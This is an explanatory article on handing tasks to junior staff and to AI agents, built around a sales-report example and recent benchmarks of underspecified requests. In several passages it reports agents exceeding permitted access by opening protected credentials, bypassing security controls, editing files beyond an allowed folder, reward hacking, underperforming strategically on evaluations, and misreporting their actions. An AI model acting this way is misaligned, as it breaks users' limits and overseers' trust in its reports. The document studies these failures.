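# Delegating to People and to AI Agents: Do Worked Examples, Success Criteria and Scaffolding Prevent Specification Failures?

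## What delegating a task involves, for a person and for an AI agent

Delegating a task means handing it over along with some freedom to decide how to do it. The delegator is the person who hands over the task and later judges the result. The worker is often a junior, someone new to that kind of work, such as a trainee, a student or a new employee. Companies now also delegate to AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as files, programs and websites.

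Teachers and managers have experimented for decades with ways to hand work to juniors, and people who write instructions for AI agents now use the same advice: show an example, say what counts as good work, and support the early attempts. Whether this advice keeps an agent from doing the wrong task, or from doing the right task in an unacceptable way, depends partly on how the agent takes in instructions.

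For example, a sales manager might give a worker a folder and the instruction "prepare the monthly sales report." The folder holds two sales files for the same month, with different totals, and customer records that the company keeps private. Everyone in the office knows the privacy rule, but nobody has written it down. The worker could deliver a neat report on time and still get it wrong by adding up the wrong file or attaching a list of who bought what.

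### How an AI agent works

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. Its output depends on the prompt and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can process at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words).

The model cannot open a folder by itself. It relies on the harness, the software around it that supplies its context, runs its tools and keeps it going. For the sales report, the cycle looks roughly like this.

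1. The harness assembles a prompt from its own standing instructions, the manager's request and a description of each available tool.
2. The model produces a line of text that requests a tool, for instance a command to list the folder's contents.
3. The harness runs the command and adds the result, a list of file names, to the text.
4. The model processes the whole text again, now a little longer, and produces the next request, perhaps to open the first sales file.

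The cycle repeats until the model produces a finished report or reaches a limit on time or text. The choice of harness matters enough that the nonprofit evaluator METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose and adjust one for each new model before the real test, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Nothing in this cycle changes the model's weights. If the agent finds out halfway through that one sales file includes cancelled orders, the discovery exists only as text in the context window. That text is lost when the session ends, and next month's session starts from the same weights. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes long-term memory for such systems as an open research problem and adds that the current way of building them does not readily support continual learning.

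Engineers work around this by having the agent write things down. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* describes two methods. The harness can summarize a conversation that has nearly filled the window and restart from the summary, or the agent can save notes outside the window, where they persist. A summary can omit an important detail, but putting everything into the window makes it harder for the model to retrieve the right information. The model relates every token to every other token, so ten times as much text means about a hundred times as many relationships. A junior who sorted out the two files in October will probably remember in November, but an agent will need a note and a harness that loads it.

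### Why the worker always has some discretion

Economists study delegation through principal-agent theory. The principal delegates the work, and the agent, such as a lawyer, builder or employee, does it. This use of "agent" has nothing to do with AI. The theory starts from the fact that the worker may have different goals from the principal and knows things the principal does not.

In the simplest textbook model, the worker puts in effort *e*, and the principal receives an output *x* = *e* + *ε*, where *ε* is luck. The principal sees only *x*. A bad result may come from low effort or bad luck, and a good one may come from a careless method, so a bonus that depends on *x* pays for luck as well as effort.

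No contract closes the gap, because none says what to do in every case. Nobody foresees every case, and the sales manager may never have noticed the second file. A complete list would also often take longer to write than the task takes to do. The worker has to decide whatever the instructions leave open, and so has discretion even where the delegator meant to grant none.

Much of the economic literature concerns motives and proposes incentives as the remedy. It is uncertain how well that half of the theory fits AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they also point to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure of success without achieving what the measure stands for, and to controlled experiments in which frontier models strategically underperformed on evaluations. The sales report can go wrong even if the worker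 has only good intentions, because the folder contains two totals and the worker has no rule for choosing between them. The worker needs information rather than incentives, and the practices that teachers and managers recommend for juniors are mostly ways of supplying it.

Tomašev and colleagues offer one explanation for why delegators leave so much out. They borrow the term "authority gradient" from research on aviation and medicine, where it means a large gap in experience and rank between people who have to communicate. The senior person wrongly assumes that the junior knows something and gives an underspecified request, and the junior may not speak up. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to stay silent in a similar way, because a bias toward agreeing with users and following instructions can make them less likely to challenge a request.

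The delegator also sees only part of what the worker did. A manager who receives the finished report sees a total but doesn't see the junior choose one file over the other. An AI agent can leave a much fuller record, because the harness can log every command and every line of output. This advantage over a human worker is real but smaller than it looks. Tomašev and colleagues note that the effort of checking long records makes it harder to detect errors reliably, and that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the process that produced its answer.

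### What a handover should contain

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev and colleagues, attempts to work out what a good handover needs, whether the two parties are people or machines. It defines delegation as a sequence of decisions that allocates a task and also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries, clear intent and some means of establishing trust. Under this definition, dividing a job into parts and assigning them is not enough to count as delegation.

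Their delegator begins by looking at the task, for which they list eleven characteristics. Several apply to the sales report. Verifiability is how hard and expensive it is to check the result. A total is easy to check once someone knows which file counts. Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects. A draft saved in a folder is easier to undo than an email sent to every client. Contextuality is how much background the work requires. The sales report requires more than the request suggests, because the privacy rule is unwritten and only the office staff know it.

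The delegator then writes a specification. The left column below lists what Tomašev and colleagues want settled before work begins, and the right column applies it to the example.

| What the handover settles | For the sales report |
|---|---|
| The worker's role and its boundaries | Draft the report; do not send it to anyone |
| Resources | Use the accounts department's file and ignore the other |
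| Access to private data | Leave customer records out of the report and out of any outside service |
| Degree of autonomy | Choose the layout freely; ask before correcting a figure |
| How the delegator will verify the result | The total matches the accounts department's figure |
| Progress reports | One message after the totals, before the writing |
| Proof of capability | Earlier reports that passed review |

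They distinguish two degrees of autonomy. In "atomic execution", the worker follows a strict specification for a narrow task, while in "open-ended delegation", the worker may break up the objective and pursue sub-goals. They also propose "contract-first decomposition", a rule that a delegator should hand over a piece of work only if someone can verify its outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective or too costly to check, the delegator should split the work further until the pieces are checkable. The rule suits the sales totals better than a request for a page of useful commentary on the month, because splitting the commentary into checkable pieces would probably produce pieces that nobody wanted.

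Tomašev and colleagues distinguish outcome-level monitoring, which checks the finished product, from process-level monitoring, which follows the work as it happens. Process-level monitoring takes more resources, but they call it essential for tasks that are long or critical, or where the manner of doing the work matters as much as the result. If the agent broke the privacy rule by pasting the customer records into an outside website to make a chart, the finished report might show no sign of it, and only process-level monitoring would reveal the breach.

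Tomašev and colleagues base this whole proposal on research on organizations and on engineering practice. They do not test whether agents that receive such a handover fail less often than agents that receive a one-line instruction. Much of the design is also meant for open markets in which agents bid for tasks and software holds the payment until the work passes a check, a setting far from that of the manager and the folder. They concede that below some level of stakes, uncertainty and duration, the overhead of negotiating and verifying a task exceeds the task's value, and the delegator should skip the protocol. A monthly sales report may well be near that threshold, which is one reason to look at practices that take less effort.

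### How long a task agents can now complete

An early mistake, such as choosing the wrong file, affects more work in a longer task. METR tracks task length with the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced. This is the time that humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. METR also runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

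In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested public models on new tasks, many of them far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the exact length is less reliable than the trend.

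The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

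METR designs the tasks in its main suite to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that software can check, and compares the agents with a new hire or freelancer who has little background on the project. The time horizon therefore measures what agents can do after somebody has explained most of what they need to know. A request such as "Prepare the monthly sales report" is much less well specified, even though the job is shorter than many of METR's tasks.

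Results are weaker outside that setting. METR found that agents score substantially lower when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from the company's own employees than on METR's original suite. Missing context could explain some of the gap. Task difficulty could too, since METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations in its November tests, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. People in the field disagree about how to interpret the gap.

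### Three practices, and how to read their measured effects

Three practices for handing work to juniors have attracted the most advice, and each has a counterpart in instructions for AI agents.

- **Worked examples:** the delegator shows a solved case with its steps as well as its answer, such as last month's report with notes on how someone built it.
- **Explicit success criteria:** the delegator states the conditions by which they will judge the finished work.
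- **Scaffolding:** the delegator gives temporary support that fits the worker's level, and withdraws it as competence grows. (Engineers, METR's among them, also use "scaffold" for the harness, which is a different thing.)

Experiments on people and experiments on AI systems usually report their results in different units. Studies of learning tend to use a standardized effect size, often Hedges' *g*. It takes the difference between the average scores of two groups and divides it by the spread of scores within the groups:

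*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two averages, *s* is the pooled standard deviation, and *J* is a small-sample correction that is close to 1 except in small studies. If students who saw worked examples average 75 on a test, the others average 70 and the standard deviation is 10, *g* is about 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who saw worked examples then does better than about 69% of the others. The figure is about 58% for a *g* of 0.2 and about 79% for a *g* of 0.8, which are considered small and large effects by a common rule of thumb. Because the difference in averages is divided by *s*, the same five-point gain gives a larger *g* in a group of students with similar scores than in a more mixed group.

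Studies of AI agents more often report the share of tasks that an agent completes, and compare shares in percentage points. A rise from 40% to 50% is ten percentage points but also a 25% increase on the starting figure, and a headline may use either. The same ten-point rise eliminates a sixth of an agent's failures if it starts at 40%, but two thirds of them if it starts at 85%. A standard conversion through the odds of success gives a *g* of roughly 0.2 for the first change and nearly 0.7 for the second.

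That conversion gives little more than a sense of scale. In a study of students, *s* measures how much they differ from one another. An agent's success rate varies mainly with which tasks the experimenters chose, so we cannot tell which practice works better for whom by comparing a *g* of 0.5 from a classroom with ten points on a software benchmark.

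## What counts as a specification failure

A bad sales report may come from a vague request. It may also come from a worker who cannot do the sums or who ignored the request, and in those cases extra instructions will not help much.

A specification failure is a failure that would not have occurred if the same worker, with the same files and tools, had received the full specification. One can test for it by completing the instructions, changing nothing else, and checking whether the work now passes. Since no instructions cover every case, "full" means only that the specification includes the goal, facts and limits the delegator will use to judge the work.

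Nobody can run the test cleanly on a person, because a junior who repeats the report remembers the first attempt. An agent can start again from the same weights with only the instructions changed. Its results still vary from run to run, so one successful rerun proves little, and it is more useful to compare success rates over many runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs with the full specification and 30% with the incomplete one. Then 70 of every 100 runs with the incomplete specification fail. At least 50 of those are specification failures, and the rest would have failed anyway. The true number could be higher than 50 if the full specification also causes some runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded by luck.

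Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of test on a large scale in *LHAW*. They start with tasks on which agents do reasonably well from the full prompt, delete one or two pieces of information, and run several trials of each shortened version. They call a version "outcome-critical" if agents then always fail, "divergent" if the results vary, and "benign" if agents reliably work out what is missing. So an underspecified request does not always end in failure. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 100 original tasks from a tool-use benchmark called MCP-Atlas at least once in three tries, but only 47% of the shortened versions. Inability to do the original tasks is therefore a poor explanation for the drop. The size of the drop is less informative, because Pu and colleagues chose a mix in which half the shortened versions were outcome-critical.

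Deleting a detail can also leave a complete request for something else. If a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses the age range, the agent will find all users, and nothing in the wording shows that a detail is missing. Pu and colleagues discard such cases as "new tasks". Under the counterfactual definition they are still specification failures, and they are hard to catch because even a careful worker has no reason to ask.

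### Four versions of the sales report

The definition works well on some versions of the sales report and less well on others.

| What the manager wrote | What the worker did | What the full specification would change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepare the monthly sales report" | Added up the wrong file | The worker uses the accounts department's file and gets the right total | Specification failure |
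| A request that names the file and says to leave out customer records | Attached the customer list anyway | Nothing, because the rule was already there | Disobedience |
| A request that names the file and says the total must match the accounts department's figure | Copied in that figure without adding up any sales | Perhaps the method, if the manager also spells that out | Reward hacking, and possibly a specification failure too |
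| "Write something that shows how the month went" | Wrote a sound report, which made the manager realize that a comparison with last year was what mattered | Unclear, because nobody could have written it at the time | The test gives no answer |

Inability would look different from all four. If an agent has the right file and every rule but misreads the dates and gets the total wrong, it will get the total wrong again on the rerun.

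Disobedience is harder to identify in an agent than the table suggests. A harness may summarize a long session and drop the privacy rule from the summary. The manager wrote the rule, but the agent no longer has it when it attaches the customer list. If putting the rule back prevents the failure, it was a specification failure, even though the harness caused it rather than the manager.

Reward hacking and specification failure can overlap, as with the copied total. The shortcut meets both definitions if the agent would have added up the sales had the manager written "calculate the total from the file". If the agent would have copied the figure anyway, more detail in the request would not have helped.

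The main gap in the definition is the case of the manager who did not yet know what to ask for. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make vague requests because they need to see some results before they can form an intention. Asking such a person what tone they want gets no useful answer. Kim and colleagues train models to help simulated users discover their preferences, and report over 10% higher task performance in conversations up to 40% shorter. Calling the manager's original report a specification failure would wrongly imply that better instructions were available at the time. The manager could write a full specification only with hindsight, though the worker would probably meet it. Seeing a rough draft would have helped the manager more than writing a longer request.

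Sometimes the delegator supplies all the information, but in pieces. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned single-request tasks into conversations in which the user gradually reveals, revises or redirects the request. Performance fell substantially across model families. The models had all the information by the end, so this seems more like a failure to keep track of the request than a specification failure. The delegator's best remedy may still be to restate the whole request in one place.

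### Goals, context and constraints

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, divide a specification into three kinds of information.

- The goal is the intended end state, including what to deliver and what counts as finished. For the sales report, this might be totals by region and a one-page summary.
- The context is the people, inputs and operating details that the worker needs in order to produce the result, such as which of the two files to use and where to save the report.
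- The constraints are the rules about what the worker may open or do, what requires approval, and what must stay unchanged. The privacy rule is a constraint.

Other researchers classify these failures differently. Pu and colleagues separate inputs, such as the choice of file, from the rest of the context. They also use "constraint" more broadly, so a request for "top customers" lacks a constraint if it doesn't say whether to rank them by revenue. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that maintain live software systems. They vary how clear the request is about the intent, the target and the "blast radius", meaning how much an action may affect. They count actions on the wrong target separately from actions that go too far, and find that an unclear target causes most of the wrong-target actions. This division suits work where the main danger is a mistake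 such as deleting the wrong server.

These differences in definition matter when comparing results. Opus 4.5 still solved 92% of MCP-Atlas tasks when Pu and colleagues removed context, but only 41% when they removed inputs. Huang and colleagues find that missing context greatly reduces performance, but they count inputs as context, so the two findings are compatible.

The division used by Huang and colleagues is useful in practice for delegators because it separates what the worker needs to finish the job from what the worker needs to finish it acceptably. Their experiment scores the two separately.

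### The AM-Bench experiment

Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks from two benchmarks. The tasks include setting directory permissions, transcribing audio, scheduling meetings and producing a sales report. Each task comes with the tools it requires, distracting tools that lead to other sources or goals, and restricted tools that open protected information.

Each of the 48 tasks has a fully specified version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the incomplete versions and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers ran every version three times with each of five models (two from the DeepSeek V4 family, two from the GPT-5.6 family, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw), for a total of 20,160 runs (48 tasks × 7 versions × 20 model-harness pairs × 3 repeats).

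The sales task resembles the one in the manager's folder. The full request limits the agent to a named authoritative source, prohibits several kinds of protected data, and shows the submission format with a filled-in sample that has a figure for each region. The ambiguous-context request refers vaguely to the "available task sources", and the missing-context request also omits the submission instructions. An agent without the context therefore lacks an example as well as the name of the source.

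"Completion" means the agent produced the required output and carried out the required steps. "Compliance" means it broke none of the constraints in the full specification, whether or not it had seen them. "Success" requires both. The last column is an estimate of what answering the agents' questions could have achieved.

| Information given | Completion | Compliance | Success | Estimated success if someone had answered |
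|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents with the full specification failed in 23.5% of runs, for reasons other than a missing part of the specification. Agents without the goal failed in 87.5%. The difference is 64 points, so at least 73% of the failures without the goal (64/87.5) were specification failures. The same calculation gives about 71% for missing context and 77% for missing constraints.

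When agents were not given a goal, they followed the rules but left the task incomplete in 80% of runs, sometimes because they had stopped to ask what the manager wanted. When the context was ambiguous, they used about 69% more tokens than with the full specification, probably because they were locating and comparing possible sources, and they still succeeded far less often.

Good results on fully specified tasks did not predict good results on incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with the full specification and the lowest across the six incomplete versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro came last with the full specification and first when the goal was missing.

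### Why agents finished the job without the constraints

Without the constraints, completion was 77.5%, slightly higher than with the full specification, but success fell to zero. The agents still knew what to produce and where to find the inputs, and the constraints only ruled out actions that the required output did not depend on. In a task that involved creating cloud storage, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness finished all three runs with the full specification and all three without the constraints. It opened the account profile and the root credentials only in the runs without the constraints.

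The same agents complied in 98.7% of runs when the request stated the rules, so neither inability nor a general tendency to disobey can explain the drop to 4.7%.

The zero exaggerates how badly agents handle unwritten rules, because in at least one task Huang and colleagues both removed a prohibition and encouraged the agent to break it. The full version of the meeting-scheduling task describes one restricted tool as exposing protected credentials and not being needed. The missing-constraint version describes the same tool as providing "the complete validation packet for this task", and the request tells the agent to use any validation material that appears useful. A conscientious junior employee would probably open it too. The instructions for constructing the tasks allow this kind of encouragement in general, so it may affect other tasks as well. The result is good evidence that agents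 can break a hidden rule and still finish the work, but weaker evidence about what they would do with an unstated rule that they weren't encouraged to break.

The ambiguous version is a little closer to office work. Its scheduling request forbids "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", but the tool descriptions present the restricted files as part of the submission process. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents complied in just under half of runs.

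### What answers could have recovered

Some agents asked for the missing information, but nobody replied. Huang and colleagues estimated what a reply would have been worth. For each run in which the agent asked, they replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the fully specified version of the task. They left the other runs alone. For a single run,

estimated success = (1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*

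where *C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *F* is the success rate over three fully specified runs.

When the goal was missing, agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs. Nearly all of those runs had failed, but the same agents usually succeeded with full information. Replacing the results of those runs with the full-information results therefore gained about 76 successes per 100 runs and lost about 1, for a net gain of 75.5. Across all runs, this is a gain of about 24 points (31.8% × 75.5%), which raises success from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the constraints were missing, agents asked in only 4.9% of runs, and the estimated gain was 3.2 points. Agents may ask less often in this case because they can finish the job without noticing that a rule is missing, whereas they have an obvious reason to ask when they cannot tell what to produce.

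The estimate favors the runs in which agents asked questions. It assumes that one reply restores the entire specification, even if the question concerned a single detail, and that the agent then works as though it had known everything from the start. It also does not count rules the agent broke before asking. When Pu and colleagues gave agents a simulated user who replied, Opus 4.5's score on MCP-Atlas rose from 47% to 78%, still below the 100% it achieved with the original requests.

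Huang and colleagues also stopped every run after 300 seconds, so the results provide little evidence about work that takes an agent hours. The time limit does not explain the main pattern, since agents ran out of time in fewer than 10% of runs in every condition and excluding those runs changes the success rates by at most about three percentage points. It matters more for comparisons between models, because DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time in 17.5% of its runs on incomplete tasks, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

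The scoring is also stricter than many managers would be, and some of the failures might not have bothered the person who wanted the report. It applies the hidden full specification to every version, so an agent that sensibly stops and asks for the goal fails. It also checks the procedure. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's report passed the output checks, but the run failed on completion because the agent had skipped a required call to list the tools and used an alternative dashboard.

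### When people write the specification

The full specifications in AM-Bench came from people who knew exactly how they would score the work, an advantage most delegators don't have. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested what happens when people have to work out the requirements themselves. They gave 72 participants with training in software requirements a short description of a programming task and access to ChatGPT-4o, a much older model than those in AM-Bench. One group started straight away. Another began by filling in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. A third began with a longer template that also required conditions that must always hold, forbidden behavior, unusual cases and rules for breaking ties.

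Code from the group with no template failed an average of 21.5 of 33 hidden tests. The short template reduced this only to 19.7, and the long one to 11.4. The long template helped most with conditions that must always hold. Failures on those tests fell from 93% to 31%, and failures from unsupported assumptions fell from 58% to 24%. Failures from omitted constraints fell less, from 76% to 51%.

The difference between the groups was large and statistically significant in a direct comparison, but the long template's advantage was no longer significant after adjusting for the task and for multiple comparisons. Only one of the 24 people who used the long template produced code that passed every test. Some of the remaining failures were probably due to the model's limits and others to requirements the participants did not think of. The experiment cannot separate the two because nobody reran the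 tasks with a specification known to be complete.

### Failures that users report

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines what users complain about, whereas benchmarks test gaps that researchers choose to create. The researchers collected 163,487 posts published in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and looked for cases in which an agent departed from the user's expectations about how to carry out a task. They excluded pure inability, such as not being able to solve a programming problem. They developed a taxonomy of 23 failure categories, called MANDATE, by hand and with help from a language model, then used GPT-5.1 to label the whole collection. This identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

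Not every departure from expectations is a specification failure. Mittal and colleagues do not apply the counterfactual test, but their definitions are enough to sort the departures roughly.

| Likely verdict | MANDATE categories | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Could be a specification failure | Going beyond the task; acting without asking; asking too often; unauthorized use of sub-agents; poor planning; wasting resources; exposing information | 26.9% |
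| Usually not: the user had already set the rule, role or plan | Violating instructions; departing from the agreed plan; acting outside the assigned role; bypassing security controls | 26.7% |
| Usually not: the agent gave a false or badly judged account | Misreporting its actions, its environment, its tools or its sources; overconfidence; flattery; giving in to the user; overrating its own work | 24.1% |
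| Usually not: the agent managed the work badly | Running on without progress; stopping too early; not adapting to changes | 20.4% |
| Reward hacking | Deceptive optimization | 1.9% |

A failure's category is not enough to determine whether it is a specification failure. In Mittal and colleagues' example of going beyond the task, the user had told the agent to work in one folder and touch nothing else. The agent disobeyed by editing files elsewhere, and did so again after a reminder. In their example of acting without asking, an agent uploaded code changes to the online copy of a hobby project when the user had expected only to see them. The user had not said whether to upload anything, so a sentence in the request might well have prevented the upload.

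On this sorting, missing information is a plausible cause of roughly a quarter of the reported failures. This figure does not estimate how often specification failures happen, because people post about what annoys them, and about three quarters of the posts that reported failures came from three coding communities. The focus on how agents carry out a task also probably leaves out many cases in which an agent built the wrong thing, and the automatic labeling missed about a third of the failures in a validation sample. Still, in a large share of the complaints, the agent had the relevant instruction and did not follow it.

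### Severe failures and hidden ones

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people who regularly use agents. Each read about five categories of failure, with a scenario for each, and rated how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, people tended to rate more severe failures as harder to notice (the rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). They rated bypassing security controls and exposing information as the most severe.

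These ratings are opinions about noticeability, and nobody tested whether the users would catch the failures. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and about half of the ratings came from people who had not experienced the failure they were rating. Only one of the 14 people who rated exposure of information knew they had experienced it. People who had experienced a failure tended to rate it as less serious and easier to notice, so part of the correlation may reflect unfamiliarity.

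AM-Bench contains an example of a hidden failure. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 12 reports on website traffic, half with full information and half with ambiguous constraints. In five of those runs, it opened material that the full specification put off limits. All 12 reports were byte-for-byte identical, so a manager who read only the report could not have told in which runs the model had broken the rules.

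Delegators can also misjudge failures that do affect the result. In the experiment by Onagh and Nayebi, participants who wrote no specification overestimated their code's score on the hidden tests by about 23 percentage points. Those who filled in the long template underestimated it by about 22 points, even though their code was better.

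## The argument that advice for human juniors carries over to AI agents

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to writing instructions for the Claude models, recommends thinking of Claude as "a brilliant but new employee" who doesn't know how the office works. It also suggests showing the instructions to a colleague with little background on the task, and expecting Claude to be confused if the colleague is.

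The test would catch the problem of the two sales files, since a colleague who opened the folder would ask which one to use. It would probably miss the privacy rule, because neither a colleague from the same office nor an outsider would be confused. The colleague would follow the rule without noticing that the request leaves it out, and the outsider would have no reason to suspect that it exists.

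### Four premises

The comparison with a new employee is easy to accept as a rule of thumb, but it needs four premises to justify using a particular practice with agents.

1. The practice improves juniors' work.
2. It does so by supplying something that juniors lack.
3. AI agents lack the same thing.
4. The practice supplies it to agents too.

If all four premises hold, the practice should improve agents' work as well, unless it has a side effect that cancels the gain. Each premise can fail on its own. A bonus for an accurate report may motivate a junior, but the third premise fails if the agent doesn't lack motivation. Mentioning the privacy rule over coffee works for a junior who remembers it, but with an agent the fourth premise fails unless someone writes the rule down.

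The second premise is the most problematic because one practice can supply several things. Suppose the manager gives the junior last month's sales report with notes on how someone built it. The notes relieve the junior's limited working memory, because the junior doesn't have to keep a whole plan in mind while also working it out. The junior also learns how to do the task, including how to combine regional totals. Finally, the junior learns what the manager wants, which is to use the accounts department's file and leave out customer names.

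Strictly speaking, a specification contains only information about what the manager wants. A tip about method helps a worker who doesn't know how to do the task, but it doesn't fix a specification failure. The distinction is less clear where an office has its own way of doing things. If the manager will reject any report that doesn't round to the nearest thousand, the rounding method is part of what the manager wants.

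Juniors and agents probably lack skills and local knowledge in different proportions. A current agent can usually total a spreadsheet more reliably than a trainee, but on its first day it has no more information about the office than the trainee does. A worked example that helps trainees mainly by teaching a method may teach the agent little about the method but still be very useful because it shows which file to open.

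### Cognitive load theory

The idea that good instructions relieve working memory comes from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed from the 1980s on. Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can hold and use at once. The theory distinguishes two demands on it. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task itself, so it is higher for a multi-step problem than for adding two numbers. Extraneous load comes from how the task is presented, such as when irrelevant text surrounds a simple question. Both use the same limited capacity, so a badly presented task leaves less capacity for solving it.

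Teachers can reduce extraneous load without making the task easier. In 1991, Paul Chandler and Sweller showed that people can learn better from one source that combines related information than from separate sources they have to combine in their heads, when the pieces depend on each other. For the sales report, the equivalent would be putting the file name, the rounding rule and the privacy rule on one page.

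Some versions of the theory add germane load, the effort that goes into understanding and organizing new material. *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (Do, Dinh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 150 papers and blog posts, applies all three kinds of load to prompts. It also counts the papers that support each property of a good prompt in each of six groups of tasks. The count for including demonstrations reaches eight in one group, but the count for stating the objective clearly, which is much closer to specification, never exceeds one. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, not how large the effects are, but they suggest that the early research on prompts offers little evidence about specification.

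The theory may not apply to language models, because a person who reads a long briefing forgets the beginning, whereas a model can still access the whole prompt as long as it fits in the context window.

### CogLoadBench

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) tested whether presentation alone affects models. Its benchmark, CogLoadBench, keeps a problem and its answer fixed and changes only how the prompt presents the problem. It uses math word problems, chains of reasoning (A becomes B, B becomes C, and so on) and analogies in which the model must infer a rule from examples. The target problem usually appears among other problems that the model should ignore. The researchers created 200 problems of each type for each presentation factor.

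The table gives average accuracy across five models, in percent, first for the easier presentation and then for the harder one.

| Factor | Harder presentation | Math | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor quantity | 50 problems in the prompt instead of 1 (20 for analogies) | 89.3 → 75.3 | 93.3 → 78.6 | 75.5 → 38.3 |
| Distractor similarity | The other problems closely resemble the target | 87.8 → 79.7 | 93.8 → 97.8 | 52.3 → 21.0 |
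| Task interference | The model must also multiply two numbers | 88.3 → 85.1 | 97.2 → 94.3 | 45.0 → 38.6 |
| Discontinuity | Statements from all the problems appear in scrambled order | 89.5 → 55.1 | 97.9 → 83.7 | 49.7 → 18.5 |
| "Underspecification" | The model must infer an element that the prompt used to state | 88.9 → 81.0 | 91.3 → 54.4 | 48.6 → 37.3 |

Scrambling the order of the statements lowered math accuracy by 34 points, even though the prompt still contained every statement, labeled with its problem and its position in that problem. Someone who delegates by pasting in a long email thread and expecting the agent to piece together the request may create a similar difficulty.

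Gupta and colleagues use "underspecification" to mean indirect reference, which differs from the missing information that causes specification failures. They replaced a name with "the first person mentioned" in the math problems and with "the latter" in the chains, but the prompt still determines a single answer. The 37-point drop on chains is a reason to write "the accounts department's file" every time instead of "the latter", but it doesn't show what happens when the prompt never identifies the file.

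The models' limits also resemble human working memory less closely than the shared terms suggest. Asking the models to remember three words while they solved a problem made no real difference in math and lowered scores by only about one point on chains, but by 6.5 points on analogies. Three words would be a light load for most people too. Gupta and colleagues also trained a small classifier to detect high-load prompts from a model's internal activity. When they left one factor out of the training, the classifier could still detect high load from a large number of distractors, but it did little better than chance on similarity, interference and underspecification. The theory attributes all of these effects in people to one limited capacity, but in the models they look more like several separate weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested people on the same problems.

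The five models in the table are open and have 4 to 14 billion parameters (individual weights), making them much smaller than the models behind leading agents. Even among these five, sensitivity varied widely, and with 50 math problems in the prompt, Qwen3-14B lost 1.5 points while Llama3.1-8B lost 30.5.

Gupta and colleagues also ran a separate test on legal contracts and scientific papers that included two larger models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the contracts, adding many irrelevant passages cut the average score of those two and two Qwen models from about 74 to 48 out of 100, and on the papers, adding irrelevant papers cut it from about 46 to 24. That test did not cover scrambled order or indirect references. None of the experiments involved agents, which may be able to use their tools to sort a messy folder before they start.

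### Organizing agents like people

*The New Science of Managing Agents*, by Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), argues more broadly that research on people carries over to AI agents. It proposes a field called Agent Management Science that would take its first hypotheses from research on human organizations. One such hypothesis concerns groupthink, a group's tendency to settle too early on a shared idea. Lattimer and colleagues designed a system that makes agents explore alternative approaches to a math problem and then has a team check each promising answer.

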